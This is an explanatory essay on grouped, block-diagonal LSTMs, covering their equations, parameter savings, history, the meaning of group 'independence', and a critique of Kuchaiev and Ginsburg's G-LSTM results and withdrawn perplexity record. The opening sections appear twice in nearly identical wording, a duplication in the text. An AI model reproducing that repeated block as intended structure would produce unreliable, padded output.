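# Block-diagonal and grouped LSTMs, and whether their groups specialize

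## What a grouped LSTM is and what it would mean for its groups to specialize

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network. It reads a sequence one element at a time (a word, a slice of audio, a sensor reading) and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In a standard LSTM, every hidden unit can affect every other unit one step later. In a grouped LSTM, the designer sorts the hidden units into groups and deletes every recurrent weight that runs from one group to another. The recurrent weight matrix, which holds the weights that feed a layer's hidden state at one time step into its gates at the next, then becomes block-diagonal, meaning that all its nonzero entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal. Recent authors usually call the groups heads, a term borrowed from the transformer.

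Engineers adopted the grouped LSTM because it needs fewer weights and less arithmetic. Its division into separate parts can also suggest that each part has its own job. Whether that is true depends partly on what "separate" means, which we need the equations to define.

### The LSTM layer

At step $t$ the layer receives an input vector $x_t$ with $M$ entries and its own previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with $N$ entries, one per memory cell. In the notation of *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), a comparison of LSTM variants, and without the optional "peephole" weights from a cell to its own gates, the layer computes

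$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $z_t$ (the cell input) enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. Each of the four $W$ matrices has $N \times M$ input weights, each of the four $R$ matrices has $N \times N$ recurrent weights, and each $b$ is a vector of $N$ biases.

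The last two lines work entry by entry, so cells of the same layer affect one another only through the products $R h_{t-1}$. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) presents a library of fast GPU code built on this fact. The library treats any such network as a matrix multiplication by $R$ followed by a function that acts on each cell alone. A designer can therefore split the layer's memory into pieces by splitting only the $R$ matrices.

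One variant complicates this. Sak, Senior and Beaufays (2014), in *Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, wanted larger memories for speech recognition without the quadratic growth of $R$. They added a projection, a linear map $P$ that shrinks the cell output to $p$ numbers, with $p$ smaller than $N$, before the layer feeds it back:

$$h_t = P\,(o_t \odot \tanh(c_t))$$

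Each recurrent matrix now needs only $N \times p$ weights. With 1,024 cells and a projection to 256, the four matrices shrink from 4,194,304 weights to 1,048,576, and $P$ adds 262,144. Sak and colleagues found that this network was clearly more accurate at labelling frames of speech than a standard LSTM with 512 cells and about the same number of parameters. An ordinary $P$ blends all the cells into every entry of $h_t$, so a grouped LSTM with a projection stays grouped only if its designer splits $P$ too.

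### Splitting the matrices

Divide the hidden state into $K$ groups of $N/K$ units, $h_t = (h_t^1, \dots, h_t^K)$. Each of the four recurrent matrices takes the form

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} R^1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & R^2 & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & R^K \end{pmatrix}$$

where every block $R^k$ is a square of side $N/K$. Multiply this by $h_{t-1}$ and the part of the result that belongs to group $k$ is $R^k h_{t-1}^k$, with no contribution from any other group.

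Gao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Sequence Learning with Group Recurrent Networks*, worked out the saving for a plain recurrent network, which has one $W$ and one $R$. The ungrouped layer has $N^2 + NM$ weights. If the designer splits the input into $K$ slices as well, each group has $(N/K)^2$ recurrent weights and $(N/K)(M/K)$ input weights, and the $K$ groups together have

$$K\left(\frac{N^2}{K^2} + \frac{NM}{K^2}\right) = \frac{N^2 + NM}{K}.$$

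An LSTM has four such pairs of matrices, so both counts grow by a factor of four and the ratio stays the same. For example, with $N = M = 8$ and $K = 2$, a full pair has $64 + 64 = 128$ weights. Each group has a 4-by-4 recurrent block and a 4-by-4 input block, or 32 weights, so two groups have 64. Grouping therefore reduces the whole LSTM from 512 weights to 256. The number of biases stays at 32.

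That calculation assumes that the input weights are split into groups along with the recurrent ones, which is not true of many grouped networks. If only $R$ is block-diagonal, each gate has $N^2/K + NM$ weights, which is always more than $NM$ however many groups there are. When $N = M$, grouping therefore saves no more than half of the weights.

| Weights per gate, $N = M = 8$ | Formula | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
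|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | $N^2 + NM$ | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Recurrent matrix split | $N^2/K + NM$ | 96 | 80 | 72 |
| Recurrent and input matrices split | $(N^2 + NM)/K$ | 64 | 32 | 16 |

The two designs go by the same names. Gao and colleagues split both matrices, and so did Kuchaiev and Ginsburg in *Factorization Tricks for LSTM Networks* (2017). Their group LSTM, or G-LSTM, gives each group its own gate weights and its own slice of the input. Pöppel and colleagues split only the recurrence. They leave $W$ outside their fast code because a program can apply it to the whole sequence in advance. *xLSTM-Mixer* (2024), a forecasting model for multivariate time series, applies its input weights across all heads but keeps the recurrence within each head.

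The cell in *xLSTM-Mixer* is the sLSTM, which Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *xLSTM*. They make its recurrent matrices block-diagonal, so each has $d^2/N_h$ weights for $d$ units and $N_h$ heads. In their detailed diagram of the block, the input also reaches every gate through a block-diagonal layer, whose four blocks line up with the four heads. The sLSTM has therefore appeared in both designs, and a reader has to check a particular model's input weights to know which inputs a head receives.

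Whether the input weights are split matters more for specialization than for the parameter count. Splitting them gives each group a different part of the input, and the groups may behave differently for that reason alone. If every group receives the whole input, any difference between them must come from their starting weights and training.

Some networks with "groups" are not grouped in this sense. In *Learning Longer-term Dependencies via Grouped Distributor Unit*, Luo and Yu (2019) sort hidden units into groups that each overwrite a fixed total amount of memory at each step, but the recurrent matrix stays full.

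### Where the idea came from

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which introduced the architecture, used the word "block" with a different meaning. It defined a memory cell block of size $S$ as $S$ cells that share one input gate and one output gate. (Forget gates came later.) Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used blocks because a single cell has trouble storing an input that is spread over many units, and because a block needs only two gates however many cells it holds. These blocks were not isolated from each other. In the first experiment, which used strings from an artificial grammar, they tried three blocks of two cells and four blocks of one, and every cell and gate received input from all the cells and gates in the hidden layer.

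True block-diagonal recurrent matrices appeared in the 1990s in work on control and system identification, which fits models to the observed behaviour of machines. Sivakumar's 1997 doctoral thesis, *Architectures and algorithms for stable and constructive learning*, used them in networks without LSTM gates to ease two difficulties of training. The first was that backpropagation through time, the standard training method, stores the network's state at every step of the sequence. The block structure let Sivakumar recompute those states during the backward pass instead. The second was keeping the network stable. Checking that its activity will not grow without limit requires information about the eigenvalues of its weight matrix, and computing them after every update is slow. A block-diagonal matrix has exactly the eigenvalues of its blocks, so the check takes little computation when the blocks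 are small. Sivakumar checked stability from the relevant matrix entries and added a penalty to the training loss to maintain it.

In this early work, different networks already learned different parts of a task. Sivakumar, Robertson and Phillips (1997), in *A cascading constructive trajectory learning algorithm for block-diagonal recurrent neutral networks* (the misprint is in the catalogue record), considered systems whose motion separates into one dominant dynamic and several weaker ones. They trained one block-diagonal network on the target trajectory, then added others one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. The later networks learn something different because the training procedure gives them a different target, which the block-diagonal structure alone would not have done.

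The grouped LSTM of 2017 does not seem to derive from this line of work. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg cite none of it and name as their inspiration AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet has groups because the network did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card of the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from the same card, while those in the third layer and the fully connected layers at the end took input from both. They reported that the two-card network made fewer errors than a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, by 1.7 percentage points on the stricter measure. Because the two-card network was also bigger, this comparison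 gives no evidence that the split itself helped.

Block-diagonal recurrence is still in use. In an LSTM it removes connections between units, but recent work on linear recurrent networks uses it to add them. These networks drop the nonlinearity from the recurrence so that it can run in parallel, and many start from a diagonal matrix, in which no unit feeds any other. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) enlarges the diagonal entries into blocks so that units within a block can mix. Of the models compared, the resulting model did best at composing permutations, which tests whether a model can keep track of a changing state, and it was the only one to solve the task when training data were scarce.

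### What "separate" can mean

When someone describes the groups as separate or independent, they may be making any of three claims.

The weakest is about direct causal influence. Gao and colleagues write that there is "no connection across neurons in different groups". If an experimenter changes group A's hidden state at step $t-1$ and holds everything else fixed, including the inputs, group B's hidden state at step $t$ will not change. This follows from the zeros in the matrix, so it holds whatever the network has learned. Other parts of a model may still carry A's activity to B indirectly.

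Two groups are statistically independent if knowing the state of one gives no information about the state of the other, over the sequences the network processes. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg "postulate" that parts of the input and hidden state are independent feature groups, and describe the inputs to different groups as "assumed independent". If the input slices were independent over whole sequences, the hidden states of a trained, fully split layer would be too, because each group's state depends only on its own slice. For language, that assumption is hard to believe literally. A language model turns each word into a vector, and both halves of the vector come from the same word. Unless two words happen to share a first half, that half identifies the word and therefore determines the second half, so the two halves cannot be independent, though they may be uncorrelated. I read the postulate as a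 modelling convenience, to be judged by how much accuracy is lost by adopting it.

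## What a grouped LSTM is and what it would mean for its groups to specialize

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network. It reads a sequence one element at a time, such as a word or a sensor reading, and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. Recurrent weights feed a layer's hidden state at one step into its gates at the next, and in a standard LSTM they let every hidden unit affect every other unit one step later. A grouped LSTM divides its hidden units into groups and has no recurrent weights between them. Its recurrent weight matrix is therefore block-diagonal, meaning that all the nonzero entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal. Recent authors usually call the groups heads, a term borrowed from the transformer.

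Engineers adopted grouped LSTMs because they need fewer weights and less arithmetic. The division into separate parts also suggests that each part might have its own job. Whether it does depends partly on what "separate" means, which we need the equations to define.

### The LSTM layer

At step $t$ the layer receives an input vector $x_t$ with $M$ entries and its own previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with $N$ entries, one per memory cell. In the notation of *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015), a comparison of LSTM variants, and without the optional "peephole" weights from a cell to its own gates, the layer computes

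$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$z_t = \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $z_t$ (the cell input) enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes to the hidden state. Each of the four $W$ matrices has $N \times M$ input weights, each of the four $R$ matrices has $N \times N$ recurrent weights, and each $b$ is a vector of $N$ biases.

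The last two lines work entry by entry, so cells of the same layer affect one another only through the products $R h_{t-1}$. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) presents a library of fast GPU code built around this structure. It describes any such network as a matrix multiplication by $R$ followed by a function that acts on each cell alone. Splitting the layer's memory into groups therefore requires splitting only the $R$ matrices.

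One variant complicates this. Sak, Senior and Beaufays (2014), in *Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, wanted larger memories for speech recognition without the quadratic growth of $R$. They added a projection, a linear map $P$ that shrinks the cell output to $p$ numbers, with $p$ smaller than $N$, before the layer feeds it back:

$$h_t = P\,(o_t \odot \tanh(c_t))$$

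Each recurrent matrix now needs $N \times p$ weights. With 1,024 cells and a projection to 256, the four matrices shrink from 4,194,304 weights to 1,048,576, and $P$ itself adds 262,144. Sak and colleagues found that this network labelled frames of speech clearly more accurately than a standard LSTM with 512 cells and about as many parameters in total. An ordinary $P$ mixes all the cells into every entry of $h_t$, so a grouped LSTM with a projection stays grouped only if its designer splits $P$ too.

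### Splitting the matrices

Divide the hidden state into $K$ groups of $N/K$ units, $h_t = (h_t^1, \dots, h_t^K)$. Each of the four recurrent matrices takes the form

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} R^1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ 0 & R^2 & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & R^K \end{pmatrix}$$

where every block $R^k$ is a square of side $N/K$. Multiply this by $h_{t-1}$, and the part of the result that belongs to group $k$ is $R^k h_{t-1}^k$, with no contribution from any other group.

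Gao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Sequence Learning with Group Recurrent Networks*, worked out the saving for a plain recurrent network, which has one $W$ and one $R$. The ungrouped layer has $N^2 + NM$ weights. If the designer splits the input into $K$ slices as well, each group has $(N/K)^2$ recurrent weights and $(N/K)(M/K)$ input weights, and the $K$ groups together have

$$K\left(\frac{N^2}{K^2} + \frac{NM}{K^2}\right) = \frac{N^2 + NM}{K}.$$

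An LSTM has four such pairs of matrices, so both counts are multiplied by four and their ratio stays the same. For example, with $N = M = 8$ and $K = 2$, the full pair has $64 + 64 = 128$ weights. Each group has a 4-by-4 recurrent block and a 4-by-4 input block, which is 32 weights, so the two groups have 64. Across all four pairs, grouping reduces the number of weights from 512 to 256. The LSTM has 32 biases with or without grouping.

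That calculation assumes that the input weights are split into groups along with the recurrent ones, but many grouped networks split only the recurrent weights. If only $R$ is block-diagonal, each gate has $N^2/K + NM$ weights. Adding groups shrinks only the first term, so the count always stays above $NM$. When $N = M$, the saving is therefore always less than half.

| Weights per gate, $N = M = 8$ | Formula | $K=2$ | $K=4$ | $K=8$ |
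|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | $N^2 + NM$ | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Block-diagonal recurrent matrix only | $N^2/K + NM$ | 96 | 80 | 72 |
| Block-diagonal recurrent and input matrices | $(N^2 + NM)/K$ | 64 | 32 | 16 |

Both designs go by the same names. Gao and colleagues split both matrices. *Factorization Tricks for LSTM Networks* (Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, 2017) does too, and its group LSTM, or G-LSTM, gives each group its own gate weights and its own slice of the input. Pöppel and colleagues split only the recurrence. They leave $W$ outside their fast code because a program can apply it to the whole sequence in advance. *xLSTM-Mixer* (2024), a forecasting model for multivariate time series, has input weights that act across all heads and a recurrence that stays inside each one.

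The cell in *xLSTM-Mixer* is the sLSTM, which Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *xLSTM*. Its recurrent matrices are block-diagonal, so each has $d^2/N_h$ weights for $d$ units and $N_h$ heads. In the detailed diagram in *xLSTM*, the input to every gate also passes through a block-diagonal layer, with four blocks that line up with the four heads. The sLSTM exists both with and without block-diagonal input weights, so a reader has to check the particular model's input weights to know which parts of the input a head receives.

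Whether the input weights are split between groups matters more for specialization than for the parameter count. If they are split, each group reads a different part of the input, and the groups may end up behaving differently for that reason alone. If every group reads the whole input, any difference between them has to come from their starting weights and training.

Some networks with "groups" are not grouped in this sense. In *Learning Longer-term Dependencies via Grouped Distributor Unit*, Luo and Yu (2019) divide hidden units into groups and fix the total amount of memory each group overwrites at each step, but they keep the recurrent matrix full.

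### Where the idea came from

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) introduced the LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory*, where "block" had a different meaning. They defined a memory cell block of size $S$ as $S$ cells that share one input gate and one output gate (forget gates came later). They used blocks because a single cell has trouble storing a distributed input, and because a block needs only two gates however many cells it holds. The blocks were connected to one another. In the first experiment, on strings from an artificial grammar, they tried three blocks of two cells and four blocks of one, and every cell and gate received input from all the cells and gates in the hidden layer.

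Block-diagonal recurrent matrices proper appear in the 1990s in work on control and system identification, which fits a model to a machine's observed behaviour. Sivakumar's 1997 doctoral thesis, *Architectures and algorithms for stable and constructive learning*, used them in networks without LSTM gates to ease two difficulties of training. The first was that backpropagation through time, the standard method, stores the network's state at every step of the sequence. The block structure let Sivakumar recompute those states during the backward pass instead. The second was stability. Checking that a network's activity will not grow without bound requires information about the eigenvalues of its weight matrix, and computing them after every update is slow. A block-diagonal matrix has exactly the eigenvalues of its blocks, so the check is fast when the blocks are small. Sivakumar used this to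 monitor stability during training and added a penalty to the training objective to maintain it.

This early work already included a division of labour. Sivakumar, Robertson and Phillips (1997), in *A cascading constructive trajectory learning algorithm for block-diagonal recurrent neutral networks* (the misprint is in the catalogue record), considered systems whose motion separates into one dominant dynamic and several weaker ones. They trained a first block-diagonal network on the target trajectory, then added further networks one at a time, training each on the remaining error. The later networks learn something different because they are trained on a different target, which the block-diagonal structure alone would not have made them do.

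The grouped LSTM of 2017 seems to owe nothing to this line. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg cite none of it and say they were inspired by AlexNet, the image classifier from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). AlexNet has groups because it did not fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers read only from the same card, while those in the third layer and the fully connected layers at the end read from both. The two-card network had an error rate 1.7 percentage points lower than a one-card network with half as many filters per convolutional layer. Because the two-card network was also bigger, this comparison gives no evidence that the split itself helped.

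Block-diagonal recurrence is still in use. An LSTM becomes block-diagonal by losing recurrent connections, but recent work has also produced block-diagonal networks by adding connections to diagonal ones. Many linear recurrent networks, which drop the nonlinearity from the recurrence so that it can run in parallel, start from a diagonal matrix in which no unit feeds any other. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) enlarges the diagonal entries into blocks so that units within a block can mix. Of the models compared, the resulting model did best on composing permutations, a test of keeping track of a changing state, and was the only one to solve the task when training data were scarce.

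### What "separate" can mean

People who call the groups separate or independent may have any of three claims in mind.

The most modest claim is that the groups have no direct causal influence on one another. Gao and colleagues write that there is "no connection across neurons in different groups". If an experimenter changes group A's hidden state at step $t-1$ and holds everything else fixed, including the inputs, group B's hidden state at step $t$ will not change. This follows from the zeros in the matrix, whatever the network has learned. A may still influence B indirectly through other parts of a model.

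Two groups are statistically independent if an observer who knows the state of one learns nothing about the state of the other, over the sequences the network processes. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg rely on this idea when they describe the inputs to different groups as "assumed independent". If the input slices were independent over whole sequences, the hidden states of a trained layer with both matrices split would be independent too, because each group's state depends only on its own slice. Taken literally, the assumption is hard to believe for language. A language model turns each word into a vector, and both halves of the vector come from the same word. Unless two words share a first half, that half identifies the word and so determines the second half. The halves are then about as dependent as they could be, even if they are uncorrelated.

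The strongest claim is functional specialization, in which one group carries out an identifiable sub-task and the other groups do not. *xLSTM-Mixer* comes close to this claim when it says that block-diagonal recurrence "permits specialization of the individual heads". "Permits" is probably the right word, as a small example shows.

Suppose a layer has two groups, A and B, of one cell each. Both read the same input, a single number $x_t$, and neither has a recurrent weight to the other. Both also have the same weights: gate biases so large that all the gates stay practically at 1, an input weight of 1 and a recurrent weight of 0.5 into the cell input. Each cell then computes $z_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1})$, adds the result to its memory $c_t$ and outputs $h_t = \tanh(c_t)$. If both cells start from zero and the input sequence is 1, 0, 1, the hidden states of both groups are 0.64, 0.79 and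 0.96.

If we run the sequence again and overwrite A's hidden state with 0 after the second step, A reaches 0.95 at the third step instead of 0.96, and B still reaches 0.96. The groups have no causal influence on each other. But in the undisturbed run A's state gives B's state exactly, so they are completely dependent, and they compute the same thing. If two groups of any size have equal weights, inputs and states at one step, their gates and cell states agree at the next, and so on to the end of the sequence.

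Groups that start from random weights are very unlikely to end up identical, but groups with different weights can still compute the same function. For example, renumbering the units inside group B changes its matrices but only reorders its activity. An ordinary training objective rewards low error, not differences between groups. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber raised a similar concern that two memory cells might store the same information. They proposed adding a cell whenever the error stopped falling, or starting the output gates with negative biases of different sizes so that some cells came into use later than others. Like the cascade of Sivakumar and colleagues, these remedies change how the network learns but not how its units are connected.

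Groups can also specialize without being independent. If one group counts the 1s in a sequence while another stores the latest symbol, they do different jobs, but their states are statistically related because both depend on the same sequence. If two groups instead each count the 1s in a separate, unrelated stream, they are independent but perform the same operation. Whether they are specialized depends on whether "sub-task" means the operation or the data it operates on, and an experimenter has to say which.

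Real groups may still specialize, but the zeros in the matrix cannot show whether they do. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network can have fairly high structural modularity, with most of its connections inside groups, and almost no functional modularity. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise warns that separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee them meaningful roles. Reading the weights is enough to establish causal separation, but establishing independence requires recording the groups' activity over a body of data, and establishing function requires testing what each group contributes to the task.

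## Groups as a way to save parameters and computation

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, two researchers at NVIDIA, developed the grouped LSTM in 2017 to reduce parameters and computation. They observed that LSTMs for language and speech had millions of parameters and took weeks to train on several GPUs. Most of the computation was multiplication by one large matrix, and splitting that matrix into blocks was one of two ways they tried to shrink it. On this view, a group is a piece of a matrix that a machine can store and multiply separately, and it doesn't matter what the group learns as long as the network still predicts well.

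"Factorization Tricks for LSTM Networks" postulates that parts of the input and hidden state are "independent feature groups". This makes more sense as a way to save parameters and computation than as a claim about language, because the entries of a word's vector have no meaning before training. They are learned together with all the other weights, so each slice of the vector can come to hold whatever helps the group that receives it. The postulate therefore restricts features that the network has yet to learn.

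### Two ways to shrink the gate matrix

Both methods start from the LSTM with a projection. A layer has $n$ cells, and its input and hidden state each have $p$ numbers. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg combine the four input matrices and four recurrent matrices into a single matrix $W$, which takes the $2p$ numbers in $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ and returns $4n$ numbers, one per cell for each of the three gates and the cell input. With $n = 8{,}192$ and $p = 1{,}024$, $W$ has $32{,}768 \times 2{,}048 = 67{,}108{,}864$ weights in each layer.

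The factorized LSTM, or F-LSTM, replaces $W$ with a product of two smaller matrices:

$$W \approx W_2 W_1$$

$W_1$ compresses the $2p$ incoming numbers to $r$ numbers, and $W_2$ expands those to the $4n$ that the gates need. (The order here is for column vectors.) Together, the two matrices have $r(2p + 4n)$ weights. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg chose $r = 512$, which gives 17,825,792 weights, about 27% of the original number. At these sizes, any $r$ up to 1,927 would reduce the number of weights. The method assumes that a matrix of rank $r$, whose outputs vary in at most $r$ independent directions, can replace the full one.

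The G-LSTM instead gives each group $j$ its own affine map $T^j$ (a matrix multiplication plus a bias), which turns $2p/k$ incoming numbers into $4n/k$ gate values. The $k$ maps have $8np/k$ weights in total, so two groups need half as many weights as the full matrix, and four groups need a quarter.

The F-LSTM has no groups, although it can save just as many weights. Suppose a designer has to replace a 4-by-4 matrix, with its 16 weights, by something that has only 8. Here are two ways to do it:

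$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\2&2&2&2\\3&3&3&3\\4&4&4&4\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&0\\3&4&0&0\\0&0&5&6\\0&0&7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

In the low-rank matrix on the left, every output depends on every input, but all four outputs are multiples of the same sum. In the block-diagonal matrix on the right, the first two outputs don't depend on the last two inputs, but all four outputs can vary freely. Low rank limits how many different summaries of the past the gates can use, while grouping limits which units each gate can receive input from. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg tested a low-rank network that computes all four gate values for all 8,192 cells from the same 512 summary numbers. Particular weights could make such a low-rank product block-diagonal, but the design doesn't require it.

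Kuchaiev and Ginsburg also distinguish the G-LSTM from an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several complete networks that read the same input. Each G-LSTM group reads only its slice of the input, and the layer concatenates the groups' outputs. No group makes a prediction alone, so it is awkward to ask what one group is for.

They considered the design well suited to model parallelism, where different processors each hold part of a model, because the groups could run at the same time. Kuchaiev's notes on the published code, *F-LM*, instead describe data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a copy of the whole network, works on different text, and combines its gradients with those of the other GPUs at every update. Having fewer weights helps there too, since the GPUs have less to exchange, but the published experiments did not try model parallelism, where separate groups would matter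 most.

### The One Billion Word test

The baseline was BIGLSTM, a two-layer language model from 2016 with 8,192 cells per layer and a projection to 1,024. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg trained it and the smaller versions for one week each on the One Billion Word Benchmark, using four NVIDIA V100 GPUs. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 36 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among 36 equally likely words.

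| Model | Perplexity | Parameters in the LSTM layers | Words per second | Updates in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.1 | 151,060,480 | 33,800 | 0.99 million |
| F-LSTM, rank 512 | 36.3 | 52,494,336 | 56,500 | 1.67 million |
| G-LSTM, 2 groups | 36.0 | 83,951,616 | 47,100 | 1.37 million |
| G-LSTM, 4 groups | 40.6 | 50,397,184 | 56,000 | 1.65 million |
| G-LSTM, 8 groups | 39.4 | 33,619,968 | 58,500 | 1.70 million |

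The speeds and update counts in the table come from okuchaiev. The paper lists 41,700 words per second for two groups, and lower update counts for four and eight, but those figures seem to be left over from an earlier version of its table. Each update covers 20,480 words (four GPUs, 256 sequences on each, 20 words at a time), so 1.37 million updates in a week is about 46,400 words per second, close to the figure in the code notes.

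The two-group result supports the engineering view. The network has 44% fewer parameters in its LSTM layers, processes 39% more words per second, and is 0.9 points behind the baseline after the week of training. Networks with more groups do much worse, but eight groups beat four by 1.2 points with a third fewer weights. If each further cut reduced accuracy, eight groups should have come last. The eight-group network made 3% more updates, which seems too few to explain the gap. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg give one result per model, all at the same learning rate, and do not discuss the reversal. It could be due to chance differences between runs or a learning rate that happened to suit one network better, so I would not read a trend into the last two rows.

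The F-LSTM and the four-group G-LSTM have nearly the same number of parameters and run at nearly the same speed, but the F-LSTM is 4.3 points better. If that gap is real, the four-group network did worse more because of how it saved weights than because it had fewer of them. The F-LSTM's matrix still connects every input to every output.

Holding training time fixed also favors the smaller networks, by design. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg observed from their training curves that the model with more parameters does better after the same number of updates. The smaller models narrow the gap because they process more text in the same time. In a week, the eight-group network processed about 35 billion words, counting repeats, and the baseline about 20 billion. Comparing by time makes sense for a team with a fixed number of GPU-hours, but comparing by updates is a better way to judge how much the missing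 connections would have helped.

Eight groups cut the LSTM parameters by a factor of 4.5 but raised the speed by a factor of only 1.7. A GPU also spends time on the output layer, on moving data and on starting each small operation, and none of that shrinks in proportion to the gate matrix. The storage saving is even smaller as a share of the whole model. The vocabulary has 793,470 words, each with a 1,024-number vector at the input and another at the output, which puts about 1.6 billion parameters outside the LSTM layers. Two groups therefore remove less than 4% of all the parameters. The LSTM layers matter more for speed than for storage because the model looks up only the word vectors it needs and, during training, compares each correct word with a sample of 8,192 others.

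#### The withdrawn record

In the first version of the paper, from March 2017, Kuchaiev and Ginsburg announced a much more impressive perplexity of 24.29 as a new record for a single model, and readers may still come across that number. A G-LSTM with four groups reached it after two weeks of training on eight older P100 GPUs. After one week, the same network was at 28.17, compared with 31.0 for the baseline, 28.11 for the F-LSTM and 34.8 for a G-LSTM with sixteen groups.

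On February 6, 2018, okuchaiev reported an issue with the experimental setup that made the paper's perplexities invalid. The notice does not describe the issue. The revised paper came out later that month with the results in the table above and without the record result. The parameter counts also changed. All four original counts exactly match a gate matrix with 1,024 columns, but the equations call for 2,048. This mismatch may have been the issue itself or a separate counting error. The correction reversed the main finding, since four groups had beaten the baseline by almost 3 points of perplexity but now trailed it by 5.5.

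#### Four groups below, eight above

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg came closest to a claim about what groups might learn in a smaller experiment. They took the network with four groups in both layers and increased the number in the second layer to eight. By the revised paper's arithmetic, this lowers the parameter count from 50.4 million to 42.0 million. After a week on four GPUs, the original network had a perplexity of 29.09 and the new one 28.47. Those figures appear only in the first version of the paper. In the revised version, they call the two "very similar" but still report that the new network had the better score and was faster.

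They called such groups "hierarchical" and suggested they might help a network learn different levels of abstraction, but left the question to future research. The experiment gives little support for this idea. They measured perplexity and speed, not what any group represented, and the perplexities date from before the correction. The layout is also odd for this purpose. If nothing mixed the groups, each of the eight upper groups would read half the output of a single lower group. Information would be split further in the upper layer, but a more abstract feature usually has to combine several simpler ones.

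### What the parameter counts say about the projection

The published counts contain a surprise about the design. Besides the gate matrix, each layer has $4n$ biases and a projection $P$ that turns the $n$ cell outputs into the $p$ numbers of the hidden state. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg give equations for splitting the gate matrix but none for splitting $P$. If $P$ stays whole, it has $np = 8{,}388{,}608$ weights per layer, and two layers have

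$$2\left(\frac{8np}{k} + 4n + np\right)$$

parameters. If each group has its own projection, the last term becomes $np/k$. For two groups with a whole $P$, one layer has 33,554,432 gate weights, 32,768 biases and 8,388,608 projection weights, or 41,975,808 in all. Twice that is 83,951,616, the published number. A divided $P$ would give 75,563,008.

| Groups | Published count | With $P$ whole | With $P$ divided |
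|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151,060,480 | 151,060,480 | 151,060,480 |
| 2 | 83,951,616 | 83,951,616 | 75,563,008 |
| 4 | 50,397,184 | 50,397,184 | 37,814,272 |
| 8 | 33,619,968 | 33,619,968 | 18,939,904 |

The match is exact in every row, so the networks that Kuchaiev and Ginsburg counted almost certainly had an undivided projection. The slice of $h_t$ that group A reads at the next step therefore contains output from group B's cells, and the groups mix at every time step. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg write that each group's hidden state depends only on its own input slice, its own previous state and the cell's memory, and that "every group computation is independent". That is true of the gate computation but not of the layer as a whole, so any claim that the groups are separate has to account for this mixing.

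Because the projection is undivided, processors that each held one group would have to exchange their cell outputs at every step before any of them could continue. The projection also limits how many parameters grouping can save. With eight groups, it already makes up half of the parameters in the LSTM layers, and no number of groups can bring the total for those layers below about 16.8 million.

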